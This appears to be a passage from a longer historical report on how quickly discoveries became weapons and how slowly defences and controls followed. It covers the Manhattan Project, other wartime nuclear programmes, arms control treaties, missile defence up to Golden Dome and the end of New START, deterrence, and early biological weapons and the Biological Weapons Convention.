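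By keeping the British report in his safe, Briggs caused less delay than the story suggests. Gosling notes that Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had received a draft in July. Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October, less than three months later. Even on Ord's account, in which Briggs kept the report from American scientists for five months, the delay was only a small part of a three-year phase. The British committee had itself taken 15 months from its first meeting to its final report.

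In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly, but not beyond research and development. In November a review by the National Academy of Sciences largely confirmed the British findings. Bush reorganised the work on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt approved the review in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep it in a safe. By the spring, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the programme had plenty of money and too little time, the reverse of its earlier position. Ord dates the major commitment from September 1942, when the project got top priority for supplies and the army put in charge Leslie Groves, who had supervised construction of the Pentagon.

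The cautious American reviewers predicted the bomb's date more accurately than the more optimistic British report. In May 1941 they said a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, and in November they said it would take three or four years. The British report implied a date of mid-1943. Its cost estimate was even further off, at $20 million for a uranium plant. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. An accurate cost estimate might have made the project harder to approve.

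Not all of the three years were wasted. Researchers at Berkeley did not identify plutonium until early 1941, and the May 1941 review still discussed a type of uranium bomb that would have fizzled. But Frisch and Peierls had made the basic case for a better uranium bomb in early 1940. If US officials had treated that case as urgent then, they might have made the major commitment a year or more earlier.

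### What the money and labour went into

The table shows spending on the Manhattan Project to the end of 1945. The figures come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). The project took its name from the army engineers' first office in New York.

| Item | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee: mainly uranium separation | 1,188 | 63% |
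| Hanford, Washington: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico: bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Bomb design and other research made up about 8% of total spending. Ord puts construction at around two-thirds, while Wellerstein attributes 73% to "plant" and the rest to operations. Plant accounts for 91% of the research and development budget, so it probably included large one-off purchases as well as buildings.

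Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". But the project depended on scientists more than its budget suggests, because they were cheap to employ but almost impossible to replace. Radar also needed many of the same people. With more money, the project could have built another factory within a year or two, but it could not have trained many more first-rate physicists before the war ended.

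The Manhattan Project grew very quickly once it had support. It existed mostly on paper in late 1942, but by June 1944 it employed 125,310 people, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). That figure excludes several thousand military staff. It also excludes people who had already left, and about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the end of the war. Only 6,000 to 10,000 of them, or 1% to 2%, were scientists, according to an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that Ord cites.

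Spending rose more slowly than the phrase "three years of major commitment" implies. Monthly figures that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article add up to $1.1 million for the last four months of 1942. Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. Ord's total also includes $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. According to a comment under Wellerstein's article on costs, the $76 million is in 1996 dollars. If so, the true total is nearly 4% lower.

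The United States could afford the Manhattan Project. It took about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year, and in total it cost as much as nine days of American war spending.

Groves and his colleagues saved time by paying for several methods at once. In May 1942 nobody knew which would work, so the government decided to pursue four ways of making bomb material with uranium or graphite, and a fifth that used heavy water. In July 1944 the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge was running at less than half its expected efficiency, and the gaseous diffusion plant was far from finished. The first large reactor at Hanford shut down soon after it started up that September, and engineers needed months to solve the problem. Encyclopaedia Britannica (1990) compares the situation to a horse race in which nobody knew whether any horse would finish. In the end the uranium and plutonium bombs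 were ready within weeks of each other, and the air force used them three days apart.

### Why the other countries did not finish

Ord calls the war "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers with nuclear programmes started from the same published discovery. France might have been a sixth, but Germany occupied it in June 1940. The table lists what held back the four that did not complete a bomb during the war.

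| Country | Early advantage | Main error or shortage | Position in summer 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A military research office by September 1939 | Rejected graphite, relied on scarce heavy water and never began industrial production | No self-sustaining chain reaction |
| Britain | The first convincing case for a bomb, in 1940 | Too little industry and labour to spare | Its scientists were working on the American project |
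| Japan | An army inquiry from April 1940 | Almost no uranium, and separate army and navy projects | No enriched uranium |
| Soviet Union | An official programme from 1939 | German invasion, little uranium and a mistaken reactor theory | A small programme with detailed stolen information |

Germany had the best start. In the winter of 1941 to 1942 it was spending about as much as the United States and getting similar results. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Soon afterwards a reactor in Leipzig overheated and exploded. The army had concluded that a bomb was unlikely during the war and kept the work at laboratory scale. Adolf Hitler dismissed the research as "Jewish physics" in June.

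The sources give different reasons why the Germans chose heavy water over graphite. The Office of Net Assessment says they thought graphite would cost too much and take too long. Ord and Encyclopaedia Britannica attribute the choice to a faulty measurement. Both could be true, since a poor result would have made graphite seem even less worth the expense. The choice left Germany dependent for heavy water on one large plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

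The Office of Net Assessment and Ord also disagree about the main obstacle to a German bomb. The Office of Net Assessment points to a lack of resources. Ord says Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, and thinks a shortage of exceptional scientists was the greater obstacle. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. The V-2 shows that Germany could fund one very large project, but not that it could have funded a second, so a lack of resources remains a partial explanation.

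The German army's forecast was also reasonable. German officials were wrong about what was possible during the world war, but right that no bomb would be ready in time for Germany's part in it. Even the United States, which had far more money and was safe from bombing, did not test a weapon until about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Britain led the United States in theoretical work on the bomb but not in industrial capacity. When Roosevelt offered close collaboration in October 1941, Winston Churchill and his science adviser hesitated, partly because they thought Britain was ahead and did not want to give the Americans control of the weapon. By July 1942 the minister in charge was warning that Britain would soon have little left to offer. The Americans restricted what they shared from December 1942 until the two countries reached an agreement in August 1943. About 50 British scientists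 and engineers then joined the project.

Japan's efforts were tiny. In spring 1943 the army's chief researcher, Nishina Yoshio, had just over two pounds of uranium oxide. He chose a single separation method because he lacked the resources to try several, and tests in February 1945 showed that it had not worked. Germany promised two tons of ore, but the Allies sank one of the submarines carrying it and another surrendered. Ord writes that Japan quickly reached about 100 researchers, while the Office of Net Assessment counts no more than 20 or 30 at a time in the military projects. Ord may be counting Nishina's whole laboratory, which had over 110 scientists. On 21 July 1945, five days after the Americans tested a bomb, the navy's researchers agreed that nobody was likely to build one in time for the war.

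Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which the uranium was mixed evenly with another material. They calculated correctly that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make, but they did not pursue a different design that would have worked with ordinary uranium. Spies corrected this mistake in 1943, when the revived programme had only about 20 scientists. Spies also told Moscow about plutonium. They had already sent a summary of the British report in September 1941, at about the time most American scientists learned of it. Ord cites estimates that espionage brought forward the 1949 Soviet test by one or two years.

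The five programmes make a weak natural experiment because the countries differed in several ways at once and the programmes were not independent. Britain and the United States shared results, and the Soviet Union stole them. Only one programme built a bomb by 1945, so the comparison also cannot show which of its advantages was essential. The failures do show that knowing about fission was not enough, and that even excellent physicists could lose years because nobody checked a measurement or assumption.

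### How typical was the atomic bomb?

The bomb is poor evidence for how fast a discovery normally becomes a weapon, because war made governments willing to spend huge sums on something that might fail. According to the Office of Net Assessment, people who worked on the Manhattan Project said the United States could never have built the bomb in peacetime because of limits on federal spending. Fear of Germany also brought in the scientists. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

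Many of those scientists were exiles, including Szilard, Fermi, Teller, Frisch and Peierls, so Nazi persecution weakened the German programme and strengthened its rivals. Ord doubts that the Americans would have finished the bomb during the war without British help. Groves called that help "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb for Hiroshima.

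American industry was the other unusual advantage. The United States could build several enormous plants at once, knowing that some might be useless, and enemy bombers could not reach them. Few governments have had both so much spare capacity and so strong a reason to use it to turn a discovery into a weapon.

Six and a half years was an unusually short time to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, but the American programme could have been faster. Over almost half of its duration, it spent only about 1% of its budget. It also gave up early on centrifuges, a method of separating uranium that small teams made far more efficient after the war. A government that had acted in 1940 on the work of Frisch and Peierls might have had a bomb in 1944.

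Britain's later programme gives some idea of how long a bomb took to build in peacetime. The government formally decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later. It already knew that a bomb would work and could employ people who had helped to build one. The American project had neither advantage, yet took less than three years from Groves's appointment to the first test. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, about 21 and 26 years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, though both countries began serious work much later than the United States.

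## Defences and controls against nuclear weapons, 1945 to 2026

The United States turned nuclear fission into a bomb in less than seven years. In the 81 years since the first test, no country has built a defence that could stop a serious nuclear attack. The first control, the International Atomic Energy Agency, did not take effect until 1957, nearly 19 years after the discovery of fission. The two largest nuclear powers did not agree to destroy a whole class of missiles until 1987, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

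### Proposals before Hiroshima

Some scientists tried to arrange controls before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the weapon, and to make the Soviets partners in controlling it. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Roosevelt cannot have been fully convinced, because that September he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

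Ord thinks Bohr's plan had little downside in hindsight, since Soviet spies already had the main technical secrets. But the spying also weakened the offer, because Stalin had little reason to accept limits on his own programme in return for information he was already getting.

By the summer of 1945 the argument had shifted to whether to use the bomb. In June a government committee asked four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that it could not. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Harry Truman, which never reached him. It asked him to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race.

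### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on controlling atomic energy. An American group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. The group thought inspectors alone could not reliably detect cheating by a government that ran such plants.

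The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the commission on 14 June 1946, adding that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

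The order of the steps was probably a harder problem than the veto, though the veto caused the loudest dispute. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its roughly nine bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, so a compromise on the veto would probably not have saved it.

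### The second holder and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. That July, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion a few days later, and Truman announced the test in September.

In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. The United States tested the first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. It yielded 10.4 megatons, about 800 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, but was far too large for an aircraft to drop. Earlier that year Vannevar Bush, then on a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer, had pressed for a delay so that the United States and the Soviet Union could first try to agree on a ban on such tests. Other countries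 could detect such a large explosion from far away, so a ban would not have needed inspectors. The government went ahead with the test, and the Soviet Union exploded its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

In 1946 an agreement could still have prevented an arms race, because only one country had the bomb and it had very few. After 1949 neither side would disarm first, and each new bomb made cheating easier to hide. By May 1955 even the Soviet government acknowledged that a country could evade inspection and make bombs in secret. Negotiators increasingly turned from abolishing nuclear weapons to narrower goals that both sides shared, such as reducing fallout and keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

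Some people considered using force to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

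### What the treaties did

The table measures each control lag from the discovery of fission in December 1938.

| Control | In force | Control lag | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 18.6 years | Inspects civil nuclear sites for diversion of material to weapons | Operating |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 24.8 years | Bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | In force, without France and China |
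| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 31.2 years | Bars all but five members from having nuclear weapons | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | October 1972 | 33.8 years | Limited American and Soviet missile defences | Ended in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | June 1988 | 49.4 years | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 |
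| START I | December 1994 | 56.0 years | Cut each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | February 2011 | 72.1 years | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

Political crises helped start some of these negotiations, but the terms depended heavily on what each side could check. The Partial Test Ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened both governments. They also wanted to ban underground tests, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The treaty therefore covered only the places where other countries could detect a test from a distance.

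By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. This allowed them to freeze the number of missile launchers in an interim agreement signed alongside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. But satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries added more. Deep cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections on Soviet soil. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though unilateral decisions and the end of the Cold War account for part of the drop.

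Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five countries the treaty recognised as nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also reduced those countries' need for their own bombs.

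The treaty has not stopped every government from seeking nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member.

A treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely took effect in January 2021, but no country that has them has joined. By December 2026, the lag between the discovery of fission and a complete ban that binds those countries had therefore reached nearly 88 years.

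### Why missiles are hard to stop

Air defences could shoot down some of the bombers that carried the first nuclear weapons. Intercontinental missiles, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1957, were much harder to stop. A missile from North Korea would reach Boston, about 11,000 kilometres away, in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The defender faces a different problem in each part of the flight.

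A missile is easiest to see while its engines are burning, which lasts only three to five minutes. An interceptor fired from land, sea or air must usually start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* estimates that the interceptor then has only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach its target. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but each one soon moves away from the launch site. The defender would need many hundreds or even thousands of them to keep one within reach of a single missile.

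The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defender more time. But there is no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon used as a decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth would also produce a cloud of electrically charged gas that would block or distort radar signals. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would produce a cloud more than 400 kilometres wide.

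The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors that wait until then must be close to the target, so they can protect a city or a base but not a whole country.

The attacker can adapt more cheaply than the defender. The current American system has 44 long-range interceptors costing about $70 million each, and its operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. They would spend at least $280 million on each decoy balloon they couldn't tell from a warhead, and they have enough interceptors for only eight to eleven objects. The planned replacements will cost more than half a billion dollars each, including development.

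A simple calculation shows why even a good success rate is not enough. Suppose each interceptor has a chance p of hitting, the defender fires n at each warhead, and m warheads arrive. If every shot is independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵐ

If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, about the rate in American tests, and the defender fires four at each warhead, a single warhead has a 4% chance of getting through. With ten warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 34%, and the defender uses 40 of its 44 interceptors. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that there are no decoys and that each shot is independent, when a design fault could make all four miss.

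Defences against smaller missiles are a poor guide to defence against nuclear weapons. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the defenders stopped an estimated 60% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that reached the defences. About ten warheads struck their targets and did little damage, but if one had been nuclear, it could have destroyed a city.

### From Safeguard to the current system

Attackers began working on ways to defeat missile defences before anyone had deployed them. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* finds that an American laboratory was studying decoys by 1960, and that the air force sped up its work in 1961 after new intelligence about Soviet defences. The Soviet Union destroyed an incoming missile in a test in March 1961. Both sides' fear of missile defences helped drive the arms race, in which each deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

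The main reason for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was that each side could be confident of retaliating with fewer missiles if neither could protect its cities. The treaty limited missile defences rather than missiles, allowing each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The parties reduced the limit to one site in 1974.

The United States used its allowance for Safeguard, a system in North Dakota that protected missile silos. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets directly. Most trials in the Pacific succeeded, but the nuclear explosions could have blinded the system's own radars, and a large Soviet attack would have used up the interceptors. Safeguard became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the army shut it down within months.

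President Ronald Reagan restarted the effort in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete. In an early series of army tests, three interceptors missed before a fourth destroyed its target by colliding with it in June 1984. Congressional auditors later found that the army had heated the target and flown it side-on, which made it easier for the interceptor's sensor to find. The programme never produced a national missile defence.

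The current US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, fires interceptors from Alaska and California to hit warheads in space. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and ordered the military to have the system in place by 2004. To meet that deadline, the military installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

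Those tests were easier than a real attack. Only two used targets that imitated a warhead from an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when sunlight would make the target easier to see. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once, and up to 2021 they had not used realistic decoys. A ship-launched interceptor also hit a long-range target in November 2020, but the test did not show that it could pick out a warhead among decoys.

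The United States has spent about $400 billion, in 2020 dollars, on missile defence since 1957. The American Physical Society concludes that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It expects defensive capabilities to stay low for 15 years even against North Korea, whose forces are far smaller than Russia's or China's.

Supporters of missile defence blame its limits more on politics than on physics. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) argues that successive governments kept changing their priorities and funding. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Defending America* adds that even after leaving the treaty, the United States chose to defend only against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. These choices explain why it has so few interceptors, but not why the existing ones have yet to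 pass a realistic test against decoys. The lack of a successful test is the main reason to doubt that buying more would solve the problem.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including from Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. Stein, Lewis and Lair's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (FPRI, 2026) traces this idea to an air force programme of 1961, and argues that the interceptors would be expensive and easy for Russia and China to get around.

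Golden Dome's first goals are narrower than Trump's order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said the priority was to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage should be complete by 2028 and use mostly existing equipment. A second stage, with newer technology, should follow by 2035.

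Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could do what the order asks. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. Space-based interceptors account for more than half of the budget office's figure, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Guetlein says outside estimators misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the budget office's study, reports that even the $1.2 trillion system would let some missiles through in a full Russian or Chinese attack.

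None of the new interceptors has hit a target yet. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The first large tests of Golden Dome checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Senior senators question its effectiveness and cost, as Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*.

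The system affects other countries whether or not it works. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop, so military planners prepare for the defences an enemy might have by then. Russia has announced an underwater drone, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons designed to evade American defences. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos.

### After New START

New START had weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal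 understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

Those six months passed without a new agreement. Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and no talks were under way in August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

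On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It was the first meeting of its kind, but their statement contained no limits on weapons or steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also had no timetable, and that Putin said it set no ambitious goals.

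China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, which may mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate. But a treaty among three countries would be harder to design than New START, because equal limits would either let China build up or require the other two to cut their arsenals by almost 90%.

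### Deterrence or luck

With no working defence, the nuclear powers have relied on the threat of retaliation, as Frisch and Peierls recommended in 1940. Deterrence does not count as a countermeasure here because it does not reduce the damage if someone attacks anyway. The countermeasure lag is therefore nearly 88 years so far, and the undefended period is more than 81 years.

The best evidence for deterrence is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. Their leaders backed away from war in serious disputes over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to mutual assured destruction. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three presidents repeated the phrase in Shenzhen.

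Fear of retaliation cannot explain all of the restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, though neither enemy had any, and moral revulsion after Hiroshima may have been part of the reason. Teller had suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb might make people see how terrible it was. Having the bomb also does not always prevent attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

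Several near misses suggest that luck helped prevent nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

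A defender of deterrence could argue that these alarms all ended safely because people who feared a nuclear war looked for reasons to doubt the warning. That is plausible for 1979, when other sensors showed no attack, but less so for the submarine, whose crew had no contact with Moscow and thought a war might already have started. Deterrence makes leaders less likely to attack on purpose, but it also requires them to keep weapons ready to fire, which makes mistakes more dangerous.

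The absence of a nuclear war says less about the risk than it seems to. If the chance of one is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 46%. At almost 4% a year, it would have been about 5%. The real risk has risen and fallen, so no single figure is right. But the absence of a nuclear war so far is consistent both with deterrence that works very well and with a risk that would probably lead to a war within a century.

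## Biological weapons, vaccines and early controls, 1876 to 2026

In 1972 governments agreed to give up biological weapons, though the nuclear powers have never agreed to give up their bombs. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force in 1975. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In the same years, biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing work within months of the first experiments.

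Medical defence has become much faster. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome, and no earlier vaccine had taken less than four years.

### From germs to weapons

In 1876 the German doctor Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax, a livestock disease that can also kill people. This was the first convincing proof that a specific germ causes a specific disease, so 1876 is the discovery date used here. People had used disease as a weapon long before. In June 1763 British officers at Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, gave Native American envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital. The officers knew smallpox was contagious but not what caused it. If the blankets count as the weapon, it came 113 years before the discovery.

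The first organised biological weapons programme was German. Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues (2024), in *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)*, describe a secret campaign, led largely by the general staff, to infect the animals that carried Allied supplies. The campaign extended to neutral countries, and the Germans chose animals partly to stay within the laws of war. Nobody knows how much damage they did, because the same diseases spread naturally among crowded army horses. In 1917 Norwegian police arrested a German agent carrying anthrax, and British scientists revived bacteria from his supplies eighty years later.

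Japan went much further. In the 1930s an army doctor, Ishii Shiro, built up a biological weapons programme in occupied Manchuria, and its main unit killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. From 1940 Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases in Chinese cities. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. In one campaign, disease reportedly also struck about 10,000 Japanese soldiers and killed 1,700. Japan had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons, and Ishii is said to have cited the ban as evidence that they were worth having.

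Britain and the United States started biological weapons programmes during the Second World War, and the Americans had such weapons in their arsenal by the early 1950s.

| Step | Year | Years from Koch's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| German agents infect army animals | 1915 | 39 |
| Geneva Protocol in force, banning use | 1928 | 52 |
| Japan attacks Chinese cities | 1940 | 64 |
| United States renounces biological weapons | 1969 | 93 |
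| Biological Weapons Convention in force, banning possession | 1975 | 99 |

The weapon lag is 39 years for sabotage and about 64 for attacks by an army. No government is known to have had a programme before 1915, so most of the 39 years probably passed before governments recognised germs as a potential weapon. The further delay before attacks by an army has a technical explanation. Grunden and Tuovinen note that germs are sensitive to temperature and generally do not survive the heat and shock of munitions, which made them harder to use than gas.

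### Why governments gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. A six-month review had concluded that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

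Commanders had good reasons to dislike biological weapons. Disease takes days to disable anyone, so it cannot stop an attack, and it can spread to the side that released it. The germs can also contaminate the ground an army wants to take. British scientists tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990.

American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a biological attack could affect a very large area. But the United States already had nuclear weapons for that purpose, which were faster and more predictable. Biological weapons were also cheap, so perfecting them would mainly have helped poorer countries to threaten the United States. Advisers who made this argument wanted the government to give up biological weapons to discourage others from acquiring them.

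Nixon also had political reasons to give up biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from a nerve agent, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. Giving up biological weapons let him answer some of this criticism while keeping the chemical weapons his generals valued more.

Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped that demand in 1971. Governments signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975. *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The ban on possession took effect 99 years after Koch's discovery but only six years after Nixon's announcement.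 A comparable ban on chemical weapons did not take effect until 1997, partly because armies still wanted those weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention lets a government that suspects another of cheating complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. It does not provide for routine inspections. Western governments could accept this in 1972 because they thought biological weapons had little military value, so a country that cheated would gain little. The Soviet Union would probably have rejected inspectors anyway, as it did in the nuclear talks of the period.

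Soviet leaders saw more value in the weapons. In 1973 and 1974, just after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme eventually employed as many as 60,000 people. Former officials have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong.

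In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. The programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of the sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, though their hosts denied it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

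Inspections might have exposed the programme earlier, but they would have been less reliable than missile inspections. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and a government can destroy a small stock of germs quickly and grow it again. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty gives, but they still needed four years, and again the help of a defector, to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons.

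From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an inspection system for the convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Today the convention has only a small support office, while the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, has about 500 staff. Grunden and Tuovinen point out that the convention still has no mandatory verification.

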